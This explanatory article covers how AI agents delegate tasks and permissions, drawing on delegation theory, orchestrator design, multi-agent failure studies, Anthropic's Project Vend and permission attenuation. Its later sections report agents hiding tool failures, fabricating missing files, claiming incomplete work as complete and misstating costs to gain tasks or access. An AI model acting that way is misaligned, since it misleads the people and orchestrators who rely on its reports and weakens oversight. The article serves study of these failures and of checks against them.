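# How AI agents allocate tasks and permissions among themselves

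## What one agent hands to another, and why the other accepts

An AI agent is a program that chooses and takes actions to complete a task, today usually by using a large language model. When several agents work on one job, something has to determine which agent does which part and what each should be allowed to do, such as whose files it may read, whose mail it may send, and how much money it may spend. Dividing up the work is an old problem. Research on systems of many agents goes back to the 1970s, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) recount in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and by the 1990s it covered markets, auctions and the management of shared resources. The question of permissions comes from computer security, where access control determines which program may do what to which file. Language-model agents raise both problems together because an agent usually needs access to something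 to do the work it takes on.

Agents can allocate work and access in four ways. An agent with authority over the others can assign both. Agents can bid for work and take payment. They can also exchange favours (reciprocity) or vote on who gets what.

### A task, a goal and a permission

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes how a single agent runs. The language model outputs a structured request that specifies an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and its details. A separate layer of software carries out the request, the result goes back into the text the model works from, and the cycle repeats. Each step depends on what the model has read so far, including messages from other agents, so the sequence isn't fixed beforehand. One agent, the orchestrator, may split a job among sub-agents, which may split their parts again.

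The principal is the person or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down, and from the delegator, who assigns the task. When one person uses one assistant, the principal and delegator are usually the same. They differ further down a chain, where a sub-agent gets its instructions from an orchestrator and the person it works for may not know it exists.

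A delegator can give a delegatee (the agent that takes on the work) a task, a goal or a permission, and can easily be mistaken about which one it has given. For example, when a customer is late paying a small firm's bill, the agent that keeps the firm's accounts might ask a second agent for help.

One agent might give another a task, such as sending a payment reminder with specified wording at nine tomorrow. The second agent doesn't need to know that the goal is to collect the money. The instruction also doesn't give it access to the firm's mail account, and without that access it can prepare the reminder but has to wait to send it.

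One agent might give another a goal, such as getting a customer to pay by Friday. The second agent then chooses the steps, such as phoning the customer or offering instalments. The goal doesn't give it any new permissions, so it might still need someone else's approval to offer a discount, even if that would be the quickest way to get the money.

An agent might also pass on only a permission, such as permission to read the customer ledger. This creates no duty to act, so someone covering for a colleague on holiday could hold the permission all summer without ever opening the ledger.

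Much of the trouble comes from treating a goal as a permission. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that when people give agents vague instructions, they also hand over considerable authority over how the work gets done. The same happens between agents. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an assistant reads a customer record and then delegates the writing of a note, passing on authority along with the data. The paper proposes a monitor outside the language model to approve or block every upload, email or further delegation the model attempts. With such a monitor, the instruction "see that the customer pays" would not by itself give an agent access to the ledger.

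The division of labour makes sense because the words of a task or goal need interpreting, while a machine can check a permission. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do, and easier to constrain which resources it can reach. Checking the agent's identity is not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which determines whether the sender may take that particular action for that principal.

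The delegatee may also have no way of knowing what larger task its work belongs to. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tests a set-up in which one agent receives the original task and a subordinate sees only the instruction derived from it, not the original wording or the first agent's reasoning. The first agent can leave out sensitive context or rephrase the intent. In the office, the agent that posts the reminder cannot tell whether the addressee owes anything.

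### Delegation and adoption

The standard theory of these transfers predates language models. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) gives three reasons for developing such a theory: the usual notion of an agent relies on the idea of acting on someone's behalf, an agent's autonomy depends on how others delegate to it, and explaining cooperation requires an account of both sides of the handover. Falcone and Castelfranchi restated the theory more briefly a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*.

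Agent A delegates to agent B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in its own plan. This is written Delegates(A, B, x), where x is a pair (α, g) made up of an action α and the state of the world g that results from it. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly one A doesn't know about. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the whole pair a task, which is broader than the ordinary sense of "do this". The difference between a task and a goal then depends on how much of the pair A specifies.

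Delegation ranges from close to open. In close delegation, A specifies everything and B only executes, as with the reminder letter. In open delegation, A names only a result or an abstract action, as with payment by Friday. A often has to delegate openly because doing the job well takes local and current knowledge that A lacks. B must then search for a plan, choose among alternatives and judge whether the chosen one is working, and A may never learn which plan B followed.

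B does not even have to know. In weak delegation A simply exploits what B was going to do anyway. A has the goal, believes that B is able to reach it and will do so in time, and prefers to get it through B; that much amounts to trust. A then decides to rely on B and not to do the job itself. *Delegation and mental states*, a logical treatment of the theory, has a domestic case in which Gabriela expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom. Strict delegation needs an agreement. B knows that A is relying on it, accepts, and commits itself to A, and each believes that the other believes all this. (For a program, "believes" need mean no more than that it stores some information and acts on it.)

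B's side of the agreement is goal adoption, for which Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, gives a formal definition. With the two agents named as above, it runs:

Goal-adopt(B, A, p) = R-Goal(B, p, Bel(B, Goal(A, p)))

B has the goal p because it believes that A has the goal p, and B drops the goal if it stops believing this. Suppose the customer pays on Wednesday. An agent that had adopted the goal of getting the bill paid stops chasing the customer once it learns of the payment, but an agent that merely runs its instruction still sends Thursday's reminder.

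Adoption comes in degrees. B may give literal help and do exactly what A asked. It may overhelp, by sending the reminder and also arranging next month's payment. It may give critical help, reaching the result by another route, such as a phone call instead of the letter. The extreme case is what Falcone and Castelfranchi call hyper-critical help, in which B serves an interest that A overlooked, without performing the action or fully bringing about the result. For example, B may leave the debtor alone because the debtor is about to sign a much larger order. Any of these can cause conflict, even when both agents mean well. B's improvement may clash with parts of the plan that B cannot see, or B may lack the standing to make it.

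Falcone and Castelfranchi's account omits two things that matter for software agents. They deliberately leave out any goals B might have of its own, so their conflicts are all between a client and a willing helper. The theory doesn't cover a B that lies about its costs or takes the job to get at the ledger. They also say that questions of role and entitlement go beyond their analysis, which leaves permission largely unexplained. Castelfranchi later pointed out this gap in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, where he says that delegation in organisations means that A also empowers B, passes it some resource and transfers a responsibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds its framework for AI agents around that fuller, institutional sense of delegation.

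### Four reasons to accept

Adoption describes B's resulting state but doesn't explain why B would reach it. Castelfranchi lists authority, exchange, cooperative agreement and a request for help as ways A can assign part of a plan. When agents may be strangers to one another, it helps to distinguish exchanges with an immediate return from those with a later one. B may accept because it is told to, is paid, expects a favour back, or because the group has decided.

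Castelfranchi counts orders among the sources of adopted goals, but adds that the agent receiving an order can violate it and so still needs a motive to obey. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, goes further. His promise theory, a model of systems made of autonomous parts, starts from the rule that an agent can make promises only about itself. An order is then an "imposition", an attempt to force acceptance, and the receiver decides whether it has any effect. On this view, authority consists of the followers' own promises to follow.

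Even a sub-agent that a developer wrote to obey may not always do so. Language models sometimes decline requests, and *Delegated Misalignment* allows for a subordinate that refuses an instruction or carries out only part of it. Castelfranchi's category of goals written in from outside, with no real choice involved, may fit an obedient program better than adoption does. It is debatable whether training a model to follow instructions gives it a disposition to adopt goals or simply writes them in. Either way, the developer has largely determined how the agent will respond before any request arrives, and an impostor who can pass for the delegator benefits from that obedience.

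Payment works even when B is indifferent to A's goal or dislikes it, because B pursues the goal for what A will do in return. Castelfranchi borrows Adam Smith's example of the butcher and brewer, who provide dinner out of regard for their own interest. The weakness of payment is that B has reason to satisfy whatever triggers it, which may be less than A wanted.

A favour has much the same structure. Each agent needs the other's help with a different goal, and adopts the other's goal so that the other will adopt its own. Castelfranchi notes that cheating and failure to reciprocate can arise in this kind of relation. Money can settle the exchange immediately, but a favour leaves a debt, usually without a stated price, so B has to judge whether A will still be around and willing to help when B needs something.

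Castelfranchi observes that when agents share one goal and each needs the others to reach it, letting the others down is self-defeating. This is the most favourable case for a group decision. But a vote also binds the agents that lost it, and a loser that does not share the goal is in much the same position as an agent under orders. Groups can decide about access as well as work. *Overlaying Governance* describes a form of delegation that is valid only if several principals authorise it, for instance three out of five.

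Free help remains as a possibility. Castelfranchi grants that adoption can be altruistic and thinks it rarely is.

### Three agents, three tasks

A small example helps compare the four arrangements. Agents A, B and C face tasks T1, T2 and T3, and each agent's cost for each task is shown below.

| Agent | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The unit could measure any resource that adds up; Tomašev and colleagues count token usage, fees for outside services and energy. If each agent takes one task, there are six possible allocations. The one that uses least gives T1 to A, T2 to B and T3 to C, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Four of the others use 14, and the worst (T2 to A, T3 to B, T1 to C) uses 19. Choosing an allocation at random would use 14 on average. Letting one agent take several tasks cannot improve on 9, because each task already goes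 to the agent that uses least to do it.

An allocation can be judged by its finishing time as well as its total cost. If the numbers are hours and the agents work in parallel, the cheapest allocation finishes in 4 hours. No other allocation can finish sooner, because no agent can do T3 in less than 4 hours. A working alone would need 13. Here the cheapest allocation is also the fastest, but the two can differ when one agent is cheapest at every task. Giving that agent all the work minimizes the total cost, but it can take longer than sharing the work with agents that would otherwise be idle.

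Fairness between agents is harder to define. In the allocation with the lowest total burden, C has a burden of 4 and A only 2. Giving T3 to A, T1 to B and T2 to C makes the burdens more even, at 5, 4 and 5, but the total is 14. A would then prefer B's task, B would prefer C's, and C would prefer A's, whereas in the lowest-burden allocation no agent prefers another's task. Equal burdens and freedom from envy are both reasonable definitions of fairness, and they favour different allocations in this table.

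The table leaves out errors, meaning both work done wrongly and work done with access the principal never meant to give. Suppose C gets T3 wrong half the time and has to repeat it until it comes out right. Its average cost for T3 is then 8, and A, at 5, becomes the better choice if A makes no such mistakes. This calculation holds only if somebody notices the failures. Falcone and Castelfranchi list the options for checking: A does the check itself, gives it to B, gives it to a third agent, or drops it.

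The last measure is whether agents do best by reporting their costs honestly. The costs are private, so only A knows A's row. Suppose a coordinator asks for the numbers, gives each task to whichever agent reports the lowest cost, and pays nothing. If A reports 5 for T1 instead of its true 2, the task goes to B at 4. A now does nothing, B does two tasks, the real total rises from 9 to 11, and the work takes 7 hours. B and C can misreport in the same way, and the reports soon carry no information. If every agent had to take exactly one task, A would gain nothing from this lie, because T1 is already its lowest-cost task. Whether an agent gains by lying therefore depends on the rules. Economists call a set of rules truthful when no agent can gain by misreporting.

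Any method of allocating tasks must either obtain the agents' private costs or work without them. An orchestrator can estimate them from past runs, and an auctioneer can ask for bids. When two agents swap tasks, each needs to know only its own costs. A vote can collect rankings instead of numerical costs.

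## Authority: how an orchestrator assigns tasks to sub-agents

An orchestrator can assign tasks to its sub-agents without paying them or winning a vote, because either the developer set them up to follow its instructions or the orchestrator started them itself for this one job. It still needs to know which sub-agent suits which task and, later, whether the work is complete. Much of that information comes from the sub-agents themselves, so they can deceive the orchestrator.

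### One assignment, step by step

Suppose a firm's accounts agent is the orchestrator for closing the month's books, with sub-agents A, B and C. Task T1 is matching payments to invoices, T2 is checking suppliers' bills, and T3 is going through staff expenses. Tomašev and colleagues set out a procedure for assigning such tasks, from splitting the job to taking a task away from an agent that is failing.

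The orchestrator first splits the work into tasks. The procedure calls for "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent hands over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the orchestrator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be checked with an available test. For example, the result of "Go through the expenses" can't be verified precisely, so the orchestrator could instead assign "List every claim above the limit, with totals that match the card statement".

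Next the orchestrator chooses a sub-agent with the right abilities, enough spare time and an acceptable cost. If it knows how many hours each sub-agent actually needs for each task, it gives T1 to A, T2 to B and T3 to C, for a total of 9 hours. It can also keep a task for itself. Writing instructions and checking results take effort, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest a "complexity floor", below which an agent should do short, predictable, low-stakes work itself.

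The orchestrator then writes the instruction. For T3, it would tell C which month to cover, the spending limits, which receipts it may read, how often to report and what to hand back. After sending the instruction, the orchestrator can ask C for progress reports or watch the shared folder where C saves its work. It can follow each step or look only at the result. Following each step takes more resources, but it makes sense when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the outcome.

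When C delivers its list, the orchestrator compares the totals with the card statement. If C passed some of the work to another agent, D, C is responsible for checking D's work. The orchestrator checks C's own work and C's evidence that it checked D's.

The orchestrator can reassign a task when an agent fails a check, misses a deadline, overspends its budget or stops answering, or when a more urgent job comes up. The response depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. The orchestrator can automatically hand a half-finished list of expenses to agent A, but if agent C has botched a batch of payments, it should stop the work or call a person. Quick reassignment can also bounce a task between two barely competent agents, and a waiting period before each new handover would reduce this.

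This is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments with it. A job can still fail when every piece passes its test. Each further split also adds instructions to write and results to combine, so work that is split further is easier to check but takes more effort to coordinate.

Current products follow a simpler version of the procedure. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent writes a sub-agent's instructions and gets back a report, as *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes. Claude Code also passes on the sub-agent's messages, so outsiders can read the report that the orchestrator received. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, outsiders can't read this report. In tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's models Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 sometimes started sub-agents without being asked.

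*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, gives a sense of what developers tell an orchestrator. Its prompt allows delegation only when a subtask needs more than one step and produces something a third party could verify. The instruction to the sub-agent must be self-contained and include the reason for the task, background, limits, expected output and acceptance criteria. This comes close to contract-first decomposition with a complexity floor, but the rules are only written in a prompt, so they work only as far as the model follows them.

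### Why sub-agents seldom object

A sub-agent often won't object to a bad instruction, and Tomašev and colleagues draw on studies of human organisations to explain why. One idea they use is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or skill so wide that it hinders communication. A captain may overestimate what a junior officer knows and explain too little, and the junior officer may be afraid to ask. Similarly, a capable orchestrator may give a weaker model a task that is too hard for it. The weaker model is unlikely to object, because its training rewards agreeing with people and following instructions.

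The second idea is the zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For a language model, safety training and the developer's standing instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model carries out any request that doesn't break a safety rule. In a long chain of agents, a small misunderstanding at the top can then pass through every level, because no agent has reason to stop it. The proposed remedy, "cognitive friction", is for agents to question requests that are permissible but ambiguous in context, or ask a person to confirm them. Too many such questions would defeat the purpose, since people who get constant alerts start approving them without reading them.

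There is some evidence that the gap in ability does harm. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* tested what happens when an orchestrator relies on a sub-agent to read a record that contains a forged claim. When both were the same strong model, delegation added no errors. Errors rose as the sub-agent got weaker, because a weaker model's summary often left out warning signs that the orchestrator would have detected by reading the record itself. The orchestrator also sometimes accepted the claim even when the summary mentioned the warning signs.

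### What central checking gains and what it costs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team to measure when an orchestrator is worth having. In a centralized team, sub-agents communicate only with an orchestrator, which checks their work before combining it. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralized team, the agents debate among themselves. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct exchange between sub-agents.

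The study covered 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the five arrangements, and six benchmarks (two benchmarks left out one model). Prompts, tools and total computing budget were the same throughout, so a team couldn't outperform a single agent just by using more computation. The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change when a team did the work instead.

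| Type of task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, while independent agents cut it from 56.8% to 17.0% in sequential planning. The average change across all benchmarks and all four kinds of team was −0.3%.

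The logs show why the results were so far apart. A financial question is easy to divide because separate agents can read the news, read the company's regulatory filings and study its operations at the same time. In the crafting game, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

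Central checking helps because the orchestrator can compare several pieces of work and spot contradictions before they reach the final answer. It can also restore facts that one sub-agent left out. Kim and colleagues found that teams with cross-checking, either by an orchestrator or by peers, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where the results are numbers and so easier to verify.

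The researchers also estimated how mistakes spread inside a team. Their trace-level measure uses execution logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. Independent agents scored 17.2 and centralized teams 4.4. Failure rates differed much less. The task-level measure, which divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates show similarly small differences, with a single agent failing 53% of tasks, a centralized team 54% and independent agents 63%. On average, then, the orchestrator made up for most of the harm from splitting the work, but the centralized team did no better than a single agent.

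A centralized team also took 27.7 turns of reasoning per task, 285% more than the 7.2 a single agent took, and achieved about a third as many successes per token (the unit of text that a model processes). Since the total budget was fixed, turns spent on coordination left less for the task itself. This hurts most when each step depends on the one before, or when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. Below that rate, adding agents may still not help, as with the command-line tasks.

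Tomašev and colleagues expect orchestrators, like human managers, to have a limited span of control, meaning the number of agents they can supervise well. In the scaling study, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. The fitted formula was 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each one little for its own reasoning. The limit varies by model. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents, while centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

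A strong orchestrator can't fully make up for weak sub-agents. On the web research tasks, centralized teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents than with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents. This was true for each of the three companies' models. It fits the finding that a weak sub-agent's summary can obscure information a strong orchestrator would have noticed.

Kim and colleagues' general formula fits only modestly, explaining about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). It was better at ranking the arrangements, and predicted the best one in 87% of held-out cases. Several of its effects lose statistical significance once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks, including the interaction between single-agent success and team size, the term that directly expresses the 45% threshold. On the software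 and command-line tasks, the threshold held in 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and if the threshold is real, more tasks will rise above it as models improve.

### A chief executive for an office shop

An orchestrator's checks are of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it supervises. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives an example. A version of the language model Claude, named Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash.

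Cash's job was to press Claudius to perform. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel. In one message, Cash required its approval for all financial decisions and banned prices that left a margin under 50%. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

But some of the leniency took other forms. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects it did so despite Cash. Claudius had also gained newer models, better research tools and access to what it had paid for its stock, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling. With so many changes at once,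 nobody can tell how much of the fall in discounts Cash caused.

Cash's authority over Claudius was weak because both agents ran on the same model and were too eager to please. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were enthusiastic. They dropped the plan only after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two also spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A fixed procedure worked better than Cash's approval, which mostly added a second opinion from the same model. Once Claudius's instructions made it look up prices and delivery times before giving a quote, it had outside facts to work from and its quotes became more realistic.

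Cash nearly lost the chief executive post before starting, because a few chat messages confused Claudius about who had the job. Claudius was running a vote on what to name the chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to step in and restore Cash. If authority rests on the followers' promises to follow, as Burgess argues, then anyone who can convince a follower that it answers to someone else can take over the post.

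### False claims before the work starts

Sub-agents can also mislead an honest and competent orchestrator. Suppose the accounts agent gives each task to whichever sub-agent reports needing the fewest hours. If C claims it needs one hour for every task, it gets all three, and the total work is actually 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 hours instead of 9. The books also take 15 hours to close instead of 4. C might underreport its hours to get the access that comes with the tasks, or it might overestimate its own ability.

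C could also avoid work by overstating its cost, as A did for T1. If C falsely reports a cost of 9 for T3, that task goes to A and the total rises to 10.

The orchestrator can catch the first lie more easily. If it measures how long the work takes, it will see that T1 took C 6 hours, not 1, and it can trust C's estimates less next time. Feigned incompetence leaves no such evidence, because C never does T3. To detect it, the orchestrator would need records of C's earlier work or would have to give C the task occasionally.

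If each agent had to take exactly one task, C would gain nothing from either of these, just as A gained nothing by lying. But this rule wastes effort whenever one agent is the best at several tasks.

An orchestrator may choose a sub-agent by its label instead of considering costs. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which an orchestrator running on MiniMax-M3 could see a list labeling each sub-agent's model family. The researchers had swapped the labels so that a GPT model appeared to belong to the same family as the orchestrator. The orchestrator chose that sub-agent to inspect and install a software package. It then accepted the sub-agent's report of a successful installation without asking anyone else to verify it, although the evidence contradicted the sub-agent's assurances about safety.

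### Unfinished work reported as done

After a sub-agent finishes its work, it can deceive the orchestrator in a simpler way, by hiding that it failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in agents reporting to a human user, but an orchestrator that sees only the final report is in much the same position. They count a report as deceptive if it makes the task look successful when the record of the agent's actions shows that it failed, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

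Researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something had gone wrong. In the simplest test, the agent had to answer a question from a file, but its tools for reading files were broken. On average, the models answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. In another test, the models had to download a document that didn't exist. They fabricated it in 45% of cases, not counting those where the agent hinted that the file was fake. GPT-5, which its developer had trained specifically against deception, never fabricated the document but still concealed the broken tools in 62.5% of cases.

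Guo and colleagues suggest that agents conceal failures because training rewards answers that look complete and helpful, and because an error message such as "file not found" is just another line of text that the agent can ignore. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems lowered the concealment rate from 64–83% to 25–50% across the three models tested this way. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format cut GLM-4.5's rate from 87.5% to 52.5%, but orchestrators often demand a fixed format because it makes reports easier to combine. A form with a required field for failures might avoid the problem, though the study didn't test one.

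*DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more often when the set-up gave them an incentive to claim success, in all three types of task it tested. In one run, an agent had to revoke a set of login credentials but couldn't reach the system that held them. It correctly noted that it didn't know whether the credentials still worked, then reported the job as complete. Cash's sales targets gave Claudius a similar incentive, although Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius falsified its results.

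Many false reports are closer to carelessness than to deception. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogued misleading claims by agents that write software, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different place from the one the request concerned. Another raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but nothing changed because the search page still requested 100 results at a time. Each agent had completed a step but inferred too much from it. An orchestrator that checks only whether the tests passed would accept the first report.

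Adding sub-agents doesn't solve this problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested six models on reviewing bodies of material, in 600 runs that required sub-agents and 600 that prohibited them. With sub-agents, the models read more of the material and reported more of what the researchers had hidden in it. But when a review was incomplete, the models often still claimed full coverage in the final report or failed to mention the gaps. An orchestrator can therefore mislead whoever assigned it the task, just as a sub-agent can mislead the orchestrator.

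### How often checking is the weak point

False reports are one of many ways multi-agent systems fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Six experts read 150 of the records closely and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three of them then labelled sample records independently and agreed strongly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). A language model, which matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, applied the types to the full collection.

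The 14 types fall into three categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that system design issues, such as ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps or failing to notice that the task is complete, make up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% and faulty verification 23.5%. In one example of misalignment, an agent that managed a phone app had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the login failed repeatedly.

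One repair that Cemri and colleagues tried gave the last word to the agent playing the chief executive in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. Previously, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. The change contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate. Cash also had the last word, but this helped less. The ChatDev change fixed a procedure that let discussions stop too early, whereas the benefit of Cash's approval depended on how good its judgement was.

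Faulty verification has the smallest share, but it may matter more than its share suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the same 14 types to agents that used newer models. Wrongly approving a bad result best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes. Part of this gap is true by definition, because an agent that stops at a wrong answer has usually approved it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen in a chain of agents estimating a probability. The chain produced a confident estimate even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

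### Independent checks and their price

The obvious way to catch false reports is to check the work itself. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tests a rule under which a report of completion counts only once the system's observed state confirms it. If an agent says that it has moved a program to another server, separate software checks where the program is running. Even without faults, agents in one set of unchecked runs produced 21 false reports of completion. With the check in place, an agent whose report fails gets another try, up to three rounds or about two minutes in all. If the result still isn't there, the task ends as unverified.

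This works when a machine can observe the result. Many tasks have no such test, so the orchestrator must read the work itself or ask another agent to. In the running example, if each check takes an hour, checking all three tasks raises the total from 9 hours to 12. If each check takes an hour and twenty minutes, the total is 13 hours, the same as A would need to do everything alone.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often reports are false and how much a late discovery costs. Suppose a share q of C's reports are false, the check catches a share s of those, and finding the failure later would cost L hours more than finding it now. A check that takes k hours then pays for itself on average when

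s × q × L > k

If one report in five is false and an hour's check catches every false one, checking saves time on average when a late discovery would add more than 5 hours of work. If the checker catches only half, the threshold rises to 10 hours. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may well do worse than an independent one, as Cash did with the onion contract. By this calculation, trusting C may be the better choice when the risk is a typing error in an expense list, but it rarely is when the risk is a payment that nobody can reverse.

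The orchestrator must also act on what it finds. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which extends the work of Cemri and colleagues to agents that serve different principals, includes "detection without consequence" in its list of failures, along with relying on another agent's confirmation without checking it. For example, if B vouches for C's expense list after reading only C's summary, C is still the only agent that has looked at the receipts.

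## How permissions pass down a chain of agents

C can look at the receipts only if someone has given it access, and that access usually starts with a person. Suppose Ines, who runs the firm's accounts, wants to meet the customer who is late paying. She lets an orchestrator read her calendars and send mail for her. The orchestrator asks C to find a free hour on Thursday and passes on ten minutes of read access to her work calendar. C can't open her private calendar or send mail.

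The rule here is attenuation: each agent's permissions are a subset of those of the agent that granted them. If P stands for the set of things someone may do, then

P(C) ⊆ P(orchestrator) ⊆ P(Ines)

The same applies to any agent that C brings in. Someone who takes control of C can use one calendar for ten minutes but can't reach the mailbox. Tomašev and colleagues recommend attenuation because it keeps a break-in at the end of a chain from spreading through the system.

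An orchestrator that passes on all its permissions still obeys the rule, because every set is a subset of itself. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each sub-agent to get only the permissions its own task requires. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. An agent that handles mail well may still be a poor judge of which other agents should handle it, so it might have to consult an outside verifier before delegating. *Overlaying Governance* adds a limit on the length of the chain. If Ines sets the limit at one, the orchestrator can delegate to C, but C can't delegate to anyone else.

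### Calculating what a sub-agent gets

*Bounded Agents* turns attenuation into a calculation. A scope S has four parts: the resources an agent may touch (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). At each handover, software outside the language model combines the scope of the agent that grants access with the scope that fits the recipient's role:

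S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent can't receive a permission that the agent above it lacks, and every prohibition on the agents above it also applies to it. Suppose C's role allows it to read the work calendar and the meeting-room calendar, but the orchestrator has no access to the meeting-room calendar. C then gets only the work calendar. C also can't send anything, because its role doesn't include sending.

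There are also numerical limits, for instance on irreversible actions and computing cost. Whatever the orchestrator has used counts against the limits of the agents below it. If Ines allows three mails and the orchestrator has sent two, a sub-agent can send only one more. Otherwise the orchestrator could renew its allowance by starting a sub-agent. The paper proves that if scopes narrow and usage carries over in this way, the resources an agent could damage never increase from one agent in a chain to the next. The software gave the expected answer in all 99 simulated scenarios, which had chains of two to eight handovers.

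### Passwords, tokens and capabilities

Ines and her agents could pass access along in three ways, which differ in what the calendar service can record and what Ines can take back.

| Design | What the service can record | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password or key | Ines, whichever agent is acting | Change it, which cuts off everyone who uses it |
| Token naming person and agent | Ines and the acting agent, sometimes the whole chain | Let it expire, or cancel it separately |
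| Capability that a holder can narrow | The token and its conditions, but not always the holder | Let it expire, or cancel the original and everything made from it |

The simplest way to pass on permissions is to share a password. If Ines gives hers to the orchestrator and the orchestrator gives it to C, then C can do anything Ines can, regardless of its instructions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a variant in which a company's assistant uses a shared administrator account. When the assistant gives an employee access to some data, the log records only the account, not who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

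The second design builds on OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Ines looks exactly like her to the calendar service, so the service can't tell which of them acted. Giving the agent's token a narrow scope or a short life can still limit its access. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it represents Ines.

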